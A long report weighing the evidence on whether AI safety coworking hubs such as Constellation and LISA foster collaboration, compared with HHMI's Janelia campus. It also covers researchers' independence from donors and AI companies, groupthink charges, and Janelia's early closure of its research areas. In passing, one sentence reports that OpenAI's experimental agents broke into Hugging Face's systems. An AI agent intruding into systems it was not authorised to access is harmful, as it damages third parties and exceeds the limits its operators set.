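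People who already want to work together tend to arrange to be close, so comparing people who share a building with people who don't can mislead. Harvard Magazine's *"Water cooler" effect may improve scientific research* (2011) reports that Isaac Kohane's team at Harvard found that papers with four or fewer authors in one building received 45% more citations than papers whose authors worked in different buildings. Closeness may have improved the papers, or the strongest teams may already have worked in the same place. Studies of people who had little or no choice about their neighbours are more convincing.

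### Neighbours in a coworking building

In *Proximate (Co-)Working*, Roche, Oettl and Catalini (2023) studied 251 start-ups that rented rooms in a large American coworking building between August 2014 and January 2017. When a room became free, the managers gave it to a start-up from a waiting list, with priority for technology companies and local ones. Rooms weren't assigned at random, but the start-ups had little say over their neighbours, and pairs in nearby rooms were no more alike than other pairs.

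The researchers recorded when a start-up began using a web tool, such as an error tracker, that another start-up on its floor already used. Across 10,840 pairs, having rooms within 20 metres of each other raised the chance of adoption by 2.5 percentage points. Start-ups further apart on the same floor had no more influence on each other than start-ups on different floors. If the shortest route between two start-ups passed through a kitchen or other common area, the effect extended to about 30 metres.

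Neighbours mattered when a start-up had many tools to choose from or was buying a kind of tool it had never used, but made no difference when there were few options. This fits the idea that people learn things from neighbours that are hard to learn from a website, such as whether a tool is worth installing.

About 250 people attended the building's lunch each Friday, but the average pair of start-ups attended the same lunch only 0.27 times in 2016. Neighbours were more likely to go to the same lunch and to arrive close together in the queue. Neighbours with different kinds of business, staff and technology were less likely to queue together than similar ones, though the evidence for this is weak. But dissimilar neighbours who did socialise picked up the most from each other. Serving lunch therefore may not bring together the people with the most to learn from each other.

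Roche and colleagues also found that start-ups with a moderately varied set of neighbours were the most likely to raise more than $1 million, but only if they went to the lunches. The managers didn't assign anyone to lunch, so this may only show that sociable founders are better at raising money. The finding about tools is stronger, but choosing the same error tracker as a neighbour is a much smaller step than starting a joint project.

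### Scientists who met for 90 minutes

In *A Field Experiment on Search Costs and the Formation of Scientific Collaborations*, Boudreau, Brady and colleagues tested the next step, finding out who might be worth working with. Harvard was offering $50,000 grants for new medical uses of imaging, and applicants had to attend one of three evening events in early 2012. The organisers randomly assigned the 402 participants to rooms of roughly 30 to 40 people. For 90 minutes, half of each room stood beside posters of their ideas while the others walked round and talked to them, and then they swapped.

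Of the pairs who had been in the same room, 0.28% went on to apply for a grant together, 75% more than the 0.16% of pairs who had been in different rooms. The difference is only just statistically significant, and in some versions of the analysis it misses the usual 5% threshold. A room of 35 people contains 595 possible pairs, so the session led to less than one extra joint application per room.

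All participants later received a booklet with everyone's contact details and posters, so people in other rooms had much of the same written information. The difference probably came from talking face to face. Harvard's hospitals are separately owned and managed, so this experiment is a better guide to a hub than it first appears. But the participants also had a grant to apply for and a deadline about a month away, and people who chat over lunch at LISA usually have no such grant or deadline.

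The effect was stronger for researchers in the same clinical area, whereas in the coworking building dissimilar start-ups gained more from being close. One explanation is that people from different fields need longer than 90 minutes to see how they could help each other. *Engineering serendipity* (Lane, Ganguli and colleagues) reports an experiment with 15,817 pairs of scientists at a medical research symposium, which used wearable badges to record who met whom and then tracked their later publications. In a summary for managers, the same team (Guinan, Ganguli and colleagues, 2021) wrote that scientists learn from each other and collaborate best when they share some interests, but those in the same field may see each other as competitors.

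### Laboratories that had to move

The best evidence on joint research comes from the Jussieu campus in Paris, where 17 years of asbestos removal forced laboratories to move, often at short notice and with little say in where they went. Catalini (2018), in *Microgeography and the Direction of Inventive Activity*, used 39,527 publications to track 383 pairs of laboratories that ended up in the same building and 248 pairs that the moves separated.

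Catalini estimates that sharing a building made a pair 3.5 times more likely to publish together. The increase was about 1.5 percentage points a year, and on average only 0.4% of all pairs published together in any year, so the great majority of new neighbours still published nothing together. The increase also took at least two years to appear. In *Sharing office space increases collaboration among researchers* (2021), Arianna Salazar Miranda and Matthew Claudel used building renovations at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in a similar way. They found that joint papers became more common after researchers moved into the same building, and that the effect levelled off after five years.

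In Paris, laboratories with little overlap in topics or reading gained most from becoming neighbours. Those that already worked on similar things showed no clear gain, presumably because they knew of each other from conferences and journals. Moving laboratories apart had no clear effect on the number of papers they wrote together. Clancy, whose review of this research cites the Paris moves as evidence, concludes that being close matters a great deal for starting a working relationship but much less for keeping one going. This suggests that a hub could get some of the benefit from visits, without giving everyone a permanent desk.

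Neighbouring laboratories also cited more of the same literature over time, which helps people understand each other but may narrow their range of ideas. When neighbours published together, they were 1.36 times more likely to produce a paper in the most-cited quarter of papers. They may also have produced more weak papers, since it is easier to start a marginal project with someone down the corridor.

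However, the overall share of work that laboratories did with others on the campus fell by about two percentage points during the moves, because they lost more partners elsewhere on the campus than they gained next door. Catalini thinks the new neighbours may have been worse matches than the partners the laboratories would have chosen. A researcher who moves to Constellation could likewise find a partner in Berkeley and drop one at home, which would look like a success in Constellation's records.

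None of these three studies measured trust directly. A study of ordinary office work comes a little closer, because people must be willing to show colleagues their mistakes to get help with them. *The Power of Proximity to Coworkers* (Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais, 2025) compared software engineers at one large company before and after its offices closed in 2020, and again when staff had to return. Engineers who sat near their teammates received 18.3% more feedback on their code, and the code improved. Most of the gain went to younger and newer staff, while experienced engineers wrote less code when they sat near colleagues.

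| Study | People studied | Why they were close | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roche and colleagues | 251 start-ups in one building | Managers assigned rooms from a waiting list | Chance of adopting a neighbour's tool rose by 2.5 points within 20 metres |
| Boudreau and colleagues | 402 Harvard researchers | Organisers assigned rooms at random for 90 minutes | Joint grant applications rose from 0.16% to 0.28% of pairs |
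| Catalini | Laboratories on one Paris campus | Asbestos removal forced them to move | Joint publication became 3.5 times more likely, after two years or more |
| Emanuel and colleagues | Software engineers at one company | Offices closed and reopened | Feedback on code rose by 18.3% |

Research since the pandemic gives weaker evidence in the same direction. *The Effects of Remote Working on Scientific Collaboration and Impact* (Venturini, Sikdar and colleagues, 2025) found that scientists worked more with colleagues abroad after 2020, but that their papers had less influence, as measured by citations. Citations also tend to fall as the distance between co-authors grows, according to Physics World's *Remote work expands collaboration networks but reduces research impact, study suggests*. The pandemic disrupted research in many other ways, though, so remote work may explain only part of the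 decline.

### Applying these results to AI safety

The coworking building is most like a hub, because its occupants were independent organisations that rented space. The Paris laboratories and the software company are more like a campus. None of the studies included AI safety researchers, whose field is young and small enough for many of them to know each other's work already.

The Paris laboratories that already read the same literature gained little from sharing a building. Two specialists in the inner workings of language models probably follow each other's papers whether or not they both work at LISA. A specialist and a government official, or a specialist and a physicist new to the field, are more likely to benefit from meeting there. The results for software engineers also suggest that newcomers benefit most. On this evidence, a host should focus less on bringing established alignment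 researchers together and more on admitting people those researchers wouldn't otherwise meet.

The length of a stay is another difficulty. Constellation's fellows usually stay for six months or less, while the Paris laboratories needed two years or more to start publishing together. Some AI safety research is published faster than laboratory science, so the delay may be shorter. Even so, people with long-term desks seem more likely than fellows to start projects with their neighbours. Fellows may instead make contacts they can use later, as the research on separated laboratories suggests.

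Helping newcomers also takes time from the people who help them. If a senior scientist at Janelia spends a week teaching a new colleague, HHMI both pays for the time and gets the benefit. At Constellation, a Redwood engineer might spend a week helping someone from another organisation, which would benefit from time that Redwood paid for. Redwood may still gain by later hiring that person or getting help in return, but nobody at the hub is responsible for making sure that each organisation gets back as much as it gives.

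### How Janelia and the hubs bring people together

Janelia limits its research groups to about six people. In Harvard Magazine's *The Janelia Experiment*, Rubin explained the limit by citing sociological research that people don't have meaningful contact with more than about 20 others. Someone in a group of six therefore has room for about 15 people elsewhere on the campus, while someone in a group of 20 may have room for almost no one else. Small groups also lack some of the skills a large project needs, so they have reason to ask their neighbours.

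Rubin's figure of 20 is best treated as a rule of thumb, but Janelia has kept to the limit. Its 41 laboratories averaged between five and six people in 2019, including the leader. The building's cafeteria, pub and many glass interior walls serve the same purpose by making people easy to find. Rubin acknowledged that not everyone would be comfortable there and said he wanted to hire people who would be.

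HHMI also found that small groups and glass walls weren't enough to produce collaboration. Rubin and O'Shea reported that, unless managers resisted it, Janelia shifted from risky joint work towards maintaining successful programmes and recording individual achievements. Nearly all of its scientists eventually take jobs elsewhere, and other employers look at who is first author on a paper. HHMI therefore counts contributions to other people's projects when it hires, reviews staff and divides resources. It also gives departing group leaders money to take with them, which makes them more attractive to their next employer.

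Hubs have no such power over their occupants' careers. They rely on meals, events and the choice of whom to admit. Constellation invites guest speakers on technical research, governance and security to its weekly seminars, and its Visiting Fellows can get feedback on their research, according to the listing *Visiting Fellow*. LISA has hosted hackathons, discussion groups and short talks. Fox and colleagues mentioned Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist, among its early speakers.

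Constellation argues that it can do more than a conference because people who share a building all the time have longer to develop trust. The Paris results support the point about time. Hosts can also arrange introductions deliberately. In an advertisement for programme managers, Constellation described a surplus of good project ideas, capable people who want to work on them and experts willing to give feedback. The managers' job is to match them. The Harvard experiment suggests that matching can work quickly, particularly when there is money to apply for. A host could repeat the Harvard format in an afternoon, with posters, assigned rooms and a small grant for new pairs, at far less cost than adding desks.

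Rubin's rule also suggests that hubs should favour small member organisations. A team of 25 can fill its members' days with internal conversations in a way that a team of three can't, and its members may eat lunch together every day. A host can't limit how many people an organisation employs, but it can limit how many desks the organisation gets and spread them around the building. Because the influence of neighbours faded so quickly in the coworking building, desk placement may matter more than the number of floors.

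### What people can tell each other

At Janelia, a laboratory developing a sensor for nerve activity can give an early version to a neuroscientist down the corridor and hear within days how it fails. Both work for HHMI, so neither needs another employer's permission, and their reviewers are supposed to credit both. Rubin and O'Shea say that putting people who make tools beside people who need them greatly sped up developing reliable instruments and methods.

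At a hub, researchers owe confidentiality to different employers, which limits this kind of exchange. A researcher testing an unreleased model could recommend software to someone from another organisation, but might not be able to show the result that convinced her it worked. If the two wanted to write a paper together, their employers would first have to agree on who could use the code and how much time each person could spend. Researchers who work only with open models, or who have no employer, can talk more freely and so may gain more from a shared office.

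People in different organisations can easily tell each other which tools they use and whether they like them, which is similar to the knowledge Roche and colleagues measured. This helps AI safety teams choose software for running experiments and testing models, but it is much less than the exchange of unpublished work that HHMI wanted.

Hubs offer a wider range of methods and employers than donor-owned campuses do. According to LISA, its early users included its member organisations and people affiliated with Oxford, Cambridge, Imperial College London, Anthropic and the forecasting site Metaculus. Janelia also mixed disciplines, and biologists were a minority among its physicists, chemists and computational scientists when *The Janelia Experiment* appeared, but HHMI had chosen them all to work on a few related problems. People at a hub may have less in common, and some of their organisations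 compete for the same grants and staff.

### What the hubs offer as evidence

Besides *The Reversal Curse*, the papers LISA credited to its office in its early funding proposal include *Copy Suppression*, a study of one component of a language model, and *How to Catch an AI Liar*. LISA had been open for only months when it wrote the proposal, so a lot of the research probably began elsewhere. The list is evidence that productive researchers used the office, but not that the office brought the authors together or that they would have written less without it.

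The link between sharing an office and working together is clearer in hiring. Jessica Rumbelow of Leap Labs wrote in LISA's *Testimonials Member Organisations* that her company's first full-time research hire was a former ARENA participant whom she first met in the office. LISA hosted both Leap Labs and ARENA, so the shared office clearly played a part in that meeting, though Leap Labs might have found the same person through an ordinary advertisement. Rumbelow also valued lunchtime conversations as a source of ideas and said that members could introduce each other to useful people in government and other laboratories.

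Constellation says in a job advertisement, *Program Coordinator*, that it believes it has the "strongest and highest-output network" of AI safety researchers in the world, but it gives no measure of output. The person hired would analyse the effects of its programmes and ask users what they need, so Constellation evidently wants better evidence. None of the three hubs appears to have published a survey of its users. A survey would help a hub improve its office, but it couldn't show how much difference the office made, because people rarely know whom they would have worked with elsewhere.

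### A fairer comparison

The most important missing evidence is a comparison between researchers in a hub and similar researchers outside one. When Constellation has more suitable applicants for its Visiting Fellowship than places, it could draw lots to decide who comes first and who comes three months later, then compare the two groups while only the first is there. Three months would probably be too short to count joint papers, but it would be long enough to count new contacts, comments on drafts and joint grant applications.

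A cheaper study would use seating records. Constellation has added floors, so some of its users have probably changed neighbours. If it kept records of who sat where, it could repeat the coworking study and check whether people who became neighbours adopted each other's tools or began working together. This would compare near neighbours with distant ones inside the hub, not with people outside it, but it would help Constellation decide where to put its desks.

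Even at the largest hub, joint papers or grant applications would be too rare to show quickly whether sitting together leads to collaboration. Constellation's 200 weekly users form 19,900 possible pairs. Suppose a quarter of these pairs sat close together, and that pairs who sat apart had a 0.16% chance of applying for a grant together, like the Harvard researchers in different rooms. About eight of the close pairs would apply if sitting together had no effect, and about 14 would if it helped as much as sharing a room did at Harvard. A difference of six could easily be luck, so several hubs would have to pool their records, or one would have to collect them for several years.

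Any of these studies should also count the work people do with partners elsewhere. In Paris, counting only collaborations with new neighbours would have shown a clear gain and missed the larger loss of more distant partners.

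## Independence from donors and AI companies

Working closely together helps people at a hub exchange ideas, but it can also make them reluctant to offend one another. Researchers are independent if they can publish an awkward result without losing what they need to continue their work. A donor can withdraw their funding, an AI company can deny them a job or access to a model, and their peers can stop recommending them.

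A Janelia group leader depends on one funder and doesn't need anything from an AI company. A researcher at a shared-office hub may get her salary from one organisation and her office space from another, and may have lunch with people from the company whose model she is testing.

### AI companies at the three hubs

Constellation's *Head of Communications*, a job advertisement that has since closed, includes the companies building the most advanced AI among the participants in its network. The advertisement doesn't name the companies or give the number of their staff who use the building.

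Constellation's best-documented ties to AI companies are the fellowships. Anthropic and OpenAI each pay a group of fellows, and Constellation's staff support both groups. Some staff also know the companies well. Henry Sleight, for example, worked closely with Anthropic mentors when he built up MATS's London programme. In November 2025 Constellation also held a day of talks where people from industry could question safety researchers.

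LISA's early users included people affiliated with Anthropic who worked remotely from LISA's office, and two Google DeepMind researchers gave talks there. According to Fox and colleagues, both companies had hired LISA residents. Model testers at Apollo Research, a partner of the British government's AI safety institute, worked in the same office. People with ties to a developer could therefore work alongside people whose job was to find faults in models like that developer's.

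FAR Labs has the fewest published ties. The occupants FAR.AI listed at the end of 2023 did not include an AI company.

METR has hired people from Constellation's programmes and has unusually close contact with Anthropic, which is giving a METR team "employee-like access" to evaluate the safety of its systems. Anthropic was also in early talks with several other organisations about independent evaluation.

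### What researchers gain and lose from company ties

The hope of a job can bias which projects researchers finish, even if they write nothing false. Suppose a LISA resident has six months left on her grant and would like to work at Anthropic. She has time to finish only one of her two projects. One improves a common method of training models to refuse dangerous requests. The other suggests that an unsafe model could pass a test Anthropic relies on. She chooses the first. Her paper is accurate and useful, but its readers don't know that she dropped the other project.

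Many residents could make the same choice, and a hub may make it more tempting by introducing them to the people who would read their applications. LISA counted an AI safety job in industry as a success for a resident, and reasoned that the best researchers would have good offers outside safety. That is sensible career advice, but it gives residents a reason to stay on good terms with the companies. A Janelia group leader in year two has less reason to think about their next employer, although nearly all Janelia scientists eventually need one.

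The main benefit of company ties is access. METR's evaluators can examine systems at Anthropic that outsiders can't, and a researcher who finds a flaw in a model can explain it to someone who can fix it. A researcher who relied only on released models would be freer to criticise the companies that made them but would learn about dangerous behaviour later, perhaps after millions of people had started using a model.

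Developers also choose who gets this access, and an evaluator who knows that a company can replace it has reason to avoid criticising that company. Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) attacks METR as Anthropic's favoured evaluator. The foundation, an American advocacy group, compares AI safety experts to the researchers who studied online disinformation, whom it accuses of promoting censorship. It also objects to the political views of METR's chief executive, which have no obvious bearing on whether METR measures models accurately. Its complaint about who chooses the evaluator is more serious and applies to any company that picks its own evaluator.

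METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic at least once. According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by the AI commentator thezvi, METR questioned how Anthropic assessed the risk from its models but agreed that the risk was low. An evaluator afraid of losing access might have kept quiet about the method. A finding that the risk was high would have been a harder test of METR's independence, because it could have delayed a product.

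People also move from the companies to the organisations that evaluate them. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team for METR in late August 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*. Someone who makes that move knows where the company's tests are weak, but may still have friends or shares in the company.

Shares can also keep people from speaking while they work for a company. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 with a public warning that people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He gave up shares that would have vested two months later, according to Duncan's *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse* (2026). Companies also discourage current staff from discussing such risks, mostly through social pressure but sometimes by withholding permission, according to thezvi's *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*.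 As a result, most people who agreed to recent interviews on the subject with Palisade Research, a safety organisation, were former employees.

Hubs may make it easier for an employee who disagrees with an AI company to resign, because dozens of organisations nearby might hire her. A single campus would offer her one possible employer, which might want to stay on good terms with the company she had left. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of Constellation's users, left OpenAI and started a research team that publishes forecasts of AI development.

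### Rules on conflicts of interest

The law doesn't require American charities to have a written conflict-of-interest policy, but they have to state on their annual tax return whether they have one and whether they monitor compliance with it.

Such policies, like the English rules on trustees' interests that LISA has to follow, mainly protect a charity from its own directors and senior staff. They would do little about a researcher who worked from Constellation's office, held Anthropic shares and tested Anthropic's models, because Constellation doesn't employ her. Her employer would have to know about the shares and decide whether someone else should run the test.

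American universities that receive federal health grants have to follow a stricter rule. Their researchers must declare payments from companies connected with their work, and shares in them, worth more than $5,000. The university must make conflicts of interest in the funded research available to the public. The rule applies only to institutions that receive these grants, so it wouldn't cover a Janelia laboratory or a safety team that had only private donors.

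Duncan, a software engineer, argues that one social scene staffs the AI companies, the safety institutes and the philanthropies that fund them. A Chinese summary of his essay, Huxiu's *研究员辞职警告AI可能毁灭人类 背后理性主义亚文化浮出水面* (2026), describes the evaluators and the people they evaluate as belonging to one core circle of 40 or 50 acquaintances, with no system for recusing people who have conflicts of interest. Constellation has several times as many weekly users, so the figure can only describe an inner group. The summary calls for compulsory declarations of interest, independent replication of results and outside supervision.

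Declarations would be the easiest of these to introduce at a hub. A host could require anyone who evaluates AI models to list their employer, the source of any fellowship, their shares in AI companies and any job they were negotiating. It could then publish the list. LISA already claims the right to withdraw membership at its discretion, so it could enforce such a rule. Anthropic's stock-market listing makes holdings in the company simpler to declare, since its shares now have a public price.

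Requiring evaluators with conflicts of interest to step aside would be harder. If everyone with a close friend at Anthropic had to leave the team, too few people who understood the models might remain. Replication avoids this problem for open models because someone with no ties to the developer can rerun the test. For unreleased models, the developer would have to give a second evaluator access.

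### Publishing something the donor dislikes

Suppose a Janelia group leader finds in year two that a sensor Janelia has sent to laboratories around the world gives false readings in some cells. The discovery embarrasses HHMI. But she doesn't have to apply for funding for her next project, and her review is three years away. By then, other laboratories will probably have confirmed or refuted the result. HHMI also has good reason to want the truth, since a faulty sensor would spoil other scientists' experiments.

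A four-person organisation at LISA funded by a two-year grant has less time. If it publishes an unwelcome result in month 15, it may have to apply for more funding before anyone has checked the work. LISA can't stop it from publishing, and the funder probably can't either, but the grantmaker judging the application may have just read the paper.

Donors also differ in which research results would be unwelcome to them. HHMI funds research on how the brain produces cognition, and no particular answer would make that research pointless. Coefficient Giving funds AI safety because it thinks advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. A grantee who showed that the danger was much smaller than Coefficient Giving believes would weaken the case for their own funding and for the hub where they worked. A grantmaker that wanted to spend its money well would still want to know, but might demand more evidence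 for this result than for the opposite one.

Coefficient Giving seems to tolerate some inconvenient research. It provides most of the budget of the Forecasting Research Institute, which collects predictions from experts and professional forecasters, according to Wang's *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (2026). Professional forecasters put the chance that AI will wipe out humanity below 1%, according to Antena 3's *Un geniu al fizicii lucrează la formula care ar putea opri apocalipsa*, which draws on a New York Times feature. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts it above 10% within a decade. If Coefficient Giving wanted only alarming estimates, it would not pay to collect forecasts from a group that tends to give low ones.

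A grantee that criticises Anthropic might have more to worry about. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), joined Anthropic in January 2025 and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. That November, Joe Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy for Anthropic to help design the character of its model, Claude. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) says he showed the post to communications staff at both organisations before publishing it, but was speaking only for himself. Showing them a draft is ordinary courtesy, but an independent researcher who criticised both organisations might feel less free if she thought she had to do the same.

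Anthropic's executives favour Coefficient Giving and may also become donors through it. Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* names it as one of the two main channels expected for the new AI fortunes. Constellation's interim chief executive, Nicole Ross, used to work there. None of this shows that Coefficient Giving has punished a grantee for criticising Anthropic, but a small organisation might avoid such criticism in case it did.

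| Researcher with an unwelcome result | Who could end the funding | Next scheduled decision | Other support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Janelia group leader in year two | HHMI | Year five | No outside grants allowed |
| Flatiron group leader with a university post | Simons Foundation | Not published | University post |
| Hub organisation in month 15 of a two-year grant | Its grantmaker | Within nine months | Other funders, if it can find them |
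| Anthropic fellow in month two | Anthropic | End of month four | Other employers at the hub |

When one grantmaker dominates a hub's funding, a Janelia group leader probably has more freedom than the hub to publish a disappointing or embarrassing result. A Flatiron group leader has even more, especially with a tenured university post.

The hub organisation is better placed to criticise its funder because it has its own board and can seek money elsewhere, while a Janelia scientist who publicly accused HHMI of wasting its endowment would be accusing her employer. More AI safety donors would increase this advantage, provided the new ones didn't all own shares in the same company.

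### The charge that Berkeley's hubs share one outlook

Coxon's resignation drew press attention to Constellation. Xataka, summarising a Wall Street Journal report, describes it as the headquarters where the people who talk most about an AI apocalypse coordinate, and portrays them and Anthropic as a close-knit group. The article traces Constellation to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good, and to the rationalists, a largely online community devoted to clear reasoning. Many of Anthropic's founders and first employees came from the same circles. Hubinger, who publicly agreed with Coxon, once worked at the institute founded by Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known rationalist.

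Ynet's *אפילו המפתחים מפחדים* reports that a Journal investigation also found that effective altruism had shaped Anthropic's safety culture and that some early employees had considered buying remote land as a refuge from AI. The investigation supports the claim that people at the company and its watchdogs started from similar beliefs. It also suggests that these employees' fear was sincere, since people pretending to be afraid would have had little reason to consider a refuge.

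Complaints about the area's social life are older. Bloomberg Businessweek's *The Real-Life Consequences of Silicon Valley’s AI Obsession* (2023) described Bay Area rationalists and effective altruists who worked together, invested in one another's companies, shared houses and socialised mainly with each other. Someone in that position who came to think AI was fairly safe might have to disagree with her employer, her landlord and most of her friends. Duncan makes a similar point about overlapping friendships, romances and funding, though he says the people involved are not a secret society.

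Critics therefore see Berkeley's AI safety community as an echo chamber. Mike Winer, a physicist at the Alignment Research Center, an eight-person nonprofit in Berkeley, gave a different account in a New York Times feature that Antena 3 reported. He said that, in his experience, the people who understand the technology best are the most frightened. His own fear brought him to California in 2024, so it began before he joined his colleagues there.

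People who already fear AI may choose to work on AI safety, which would also fit Winer's history. That choice would make Berkeley look unanimous even if nobody there changed anyone's mind, and it would still leave few people in the building to argue the other side. Constellation could separate self-selection from the building's influence by asking new fellows, and applicants who narrowly missed a place, to estimate the risk at the start and end of the fellowship. If the fellows' estimates rose more, the building would be a likely cause.

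Wang makes a more serious accusation in the Stanford Review, a student newspaper. He alleges a premeditated effort by effective altruists to win public support for a government-imposed slowdown in AI. He says they exploited Coxon's resignation and an incident in which OpenAI's experimental agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He says they also used *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter calling for a slowdown that was signed by 1,300 staff at the leading American AI companies and supported by two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI.

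Wang's evidence against the two nonprofits consists mainly of their leaders' past jobs, political donations and funders. For example, Page Hedley of Guidelight once worked for Longview Philanthropy, and Guidelight's co-founder, Steven Adler, gave money to a political committee that gets most of its funds from a group financed mainly by Anthropic. Such ties are plausible in a small field, and they show that these people know each other. To show premeditation, Wang would need something like a plan or messages from before the events. Neither nonprofit runs a hub, so the ties are also weak evidence about what Constellation does.

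Other accounts fit Wang's theory poorly. Coxon told reporters, in a profile carried by the Hindustan Times, that he decided to leave on his own and then asked friends and people in AI safety for advice. Those people quickly spread his message, so there was coordination at least after his decision. A month after Wang's article, Adler said that Anthropic was "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community" and that many researchers he knew thought it "the most likely company to get everyone killed" (Nolan, 2026, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*). A front organisation for Anthropic would be unlikely to say that while the company was preparing to go public or just after it had.

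Critics have also disputed the claim that AI companies spread fears about AI to sell products or win favourable regulation. Thezvi argues that companies with that aim would not discourage staff from talking about the danger, and that worried employees would not have to resign before speaking.

The safety community disagrees about Anthropic. More than 100 people, including Coxon, protested outside its San Francisco headquarters on the day its shares began trading. Researchers in a Berkeley office tower have blamed large financial rewards and an irresponsible work culture for leading some people to ignore catastrophic risks, according to The Guardian's *The office block where AI ‘doomers’ gather to predict the apocalypse*. In response to such critics, an Anthropic spokesperson told Nolan that the company wants to show that a company can build AI carefully and still succeed, so that its rivals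 compete on safety too. Both sides agree that advanced AI could be extremely dangerous, but they disagree about whether careful companies should build it.

Some critics of the field's narrowness want it to succeed. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that AI safety may need a much broader base to achieve its goals. It notes that a protest against the AI race in March drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred marchers, mostly men and nearly all white. The protest wasn't a hub event, but a hub that relies on references from people it already knows could easily have the same problem.

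### How the hubs have responded

Constellation wrote in its advertisement for a head of communications that it had to be "sufficiently independent of any factions or unstated agendas" for such varied groups to work with it. It expected sceptical and even hostile attention from journalists and policy specialists, and wanted the new head to identify weaknesses in its credibility and push for changes across the organisation to fix them. These aims are sensible, but a head of communications can do little about who uses the building.

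Constellation's events may do more to expose its researchers to outside views. Its Senior Briefings Program brings in senior decision-makers to meet safety researchers. Rachel Weinberg, who works on events there, previously founded The Curve, a conference for people who disagree about the future of AI. Briefings mostly convey researchers' views to outsiders, while a conference like The Curve also exposes researchers to objections.

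LISA explicitly promised to guard against groupthink. It expected some of the ideas in its office to fail, and looked for humility and curiosity in applicants. But the leaders of its member organisations helped choose among those applicants, and people from one network could support very different methods while still preferring applicants who shared their view of the danger from AI.

A host could test its openness more directly by paying a critic to work in the building for three months. The critic might be an economist who thinks AI will change society slowly, or a machine-learning researcher who thinks current safety tests measure the wrong things. This would cost little compared with the budget of an ordinary fellowship programme. Some members might speak less freely with a critic around, and the host would have to promise not to edit what the critic published.

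Janelia's scientists, whom HHMI chooses to work on a few related problems, may also come to share mistaken assumptions, but outsiders can catch mistakes by testing their tools. A neuroscientist in another country can put a Janelia sensor into a cell and see whether it works. Outsiders can check some alignment research in the same way, especially when it uses open models, but they can't run an experiment to find out whether AI will escape human control in ten years. A hub where many people work on questions like that needs dissenters in the building more than Janelia does.

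## How work starts, changes and ends

A Janelia group leader can pursue a difficult problem before the year-five review only if HHMI keeps paying for that kind of work. In June 2026 Janelia's leaders confirmed they would close both of its research areas years early, which tested the promise of long-term support that Janelia uses to recruit.

### Research areas planned for 15 years

Janelia spent its first 12 years on two fields, neural circuits and imaging. Rubin and O'Shea then announced that each new research area would have a fixed term of 15 years. They reasoned that if Janelia's tools succeeded, the field would attract other funding and no longer need Janelia, and that if the work stalled for too long, HHMI should give up. They doubted that anyone could recognise either moment as it happened, so they set the end date in advance. They also hoped that a deadline would encourage scientists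 in each area to cooperate.

In a flyer, Janelia said it would run one to three research areas at a time. Eventually there would be three, with a new one replacing an old one every five years, and HHMI would choose the new ones by open competition. The cognition area was an exception, since Janelia formed it from existing programmes in 2019. The cell physiology area followed in 2022. On the original terms, these two areas would have run until about 2034 and 2037. Tool-building and computation had no fixed term because any new area would need them.

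Rubin and O'Shea also planned for the scientists, none of whom has a permanent job. After ten years, a group leader could compete for a "transfer ticket" to another institution, with continued HHMI support as an investigator. Group leaders who failed the ten-year review would get about $1.5 million to cover two years of transition. Senior group leaders have seven-year terms that HHMI can renew once. They could compete for the same ticket or, if they didn't win one, receive about three years of their usual budget. These arrangements would let HHMI close an area without implying that the people in it had done poor work.

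### The early closure

According to *Janelia sunsets rodent work, launches transparent fish project* (McMurray, 2026), Janelia is closing both areas to make room for research on Danionella, a tiny fish whose brain stays visible in adulthood. Six to eight laboratories that study rodents have about three years to finish their projects and find new posts. Janelia plans to give the leader of each of these laboratories an extra $1 million. It offered other laboratories the chance to change their focus to fit the new work.

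Rubin, now Janelia's head of biology, told McMurray that the scientists in both areas were first-rate but that their work would happen even if Janelia didn't do it. Whether work would happen elsewhere is a sensible test for an institution that HHMI built to do what universities can't. But applying it meant judging in real time whether an area still needed Janelia, which Rubin and O'Shea had thought too difficult to do reliably. Their fixed term guarded against keeping an area open too long but didn't stop HHMI from closing one early.

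Two scientists who have to leave told McMurray they felt betrayed, and asked her not to name them because they feared retaliation. One of them, a group leader, said four or five years is long enough to set up a new kind of experiment but too short to turn it into papers. Janelia doesn't let group leaders take outside funding, so those who leave will compete for university jobs against people with more papers and their own grants. The three years and the $1 million only partly offset this disadvantage.

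Janelia's advertised ten-year appointment is therefore a maximum, and passing a review doesn't protect a scientist whose whole area closes. The change also fits poorly with Janelia's stated preference for "self-assembling collaborative teams" over "top-down" projects.

An owner with this much power can also build up a neglected field quickly. Janelia's leaders expect the number of its scientists working on Danionella to rise from about 10 to 100 or more, according to Texas Public Radio's *Is a transparent fish the future of brain science?* (2026). They will triple the space for fish to 6,000 square feet. Biologists did not identify the species that neuroscientists prefer until 2021, and few laboratories study it, so no university department is likely to commit to it on that scale.

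Neuroscientists outside Janelia disagree about its choice of research topic. Kenneth Miller of Columbia University thinks Janelia has probably chosen the right animal for learning how a nervous system produces behaviour. Nick Steinmetz of the University of Washington objected to spending so much on a niche topic of uncertain value when research funding is short.

### Projects that need a lasting team

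Mapping a brain's wiring involves imaging the tissue with electron microscopes, tracing each neuron through the images with software and correcting the mistakes. Janelia's FlyEM project team was already doing this for the fruit fly in 2019. In October 2025 Janelia announced a map of more than 166,000 neurons in the brain and nerve cord of a male fly. The map, which Janelia's *Male CNS Connectome* describes as complete, therefore took a standing team at least six years. On two-year grants, the team would have had to win renewal at least twice before finishing the map.

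Janelia's fly research also contributed to a 2024 map of 54.5 million connections in the fly's brain. Janelia has to make a similar map for Danionella, covering about three times as many neurons. It also wants to record brain activity while the fish swim freely, whereas scientists now often immobilise them. Nelson Spruston, Janelia's executive director, plans to test the new methods on flies and young zebrafish first. He told McMurray it was too early to know whether Janelia would later phase those animals out as well.

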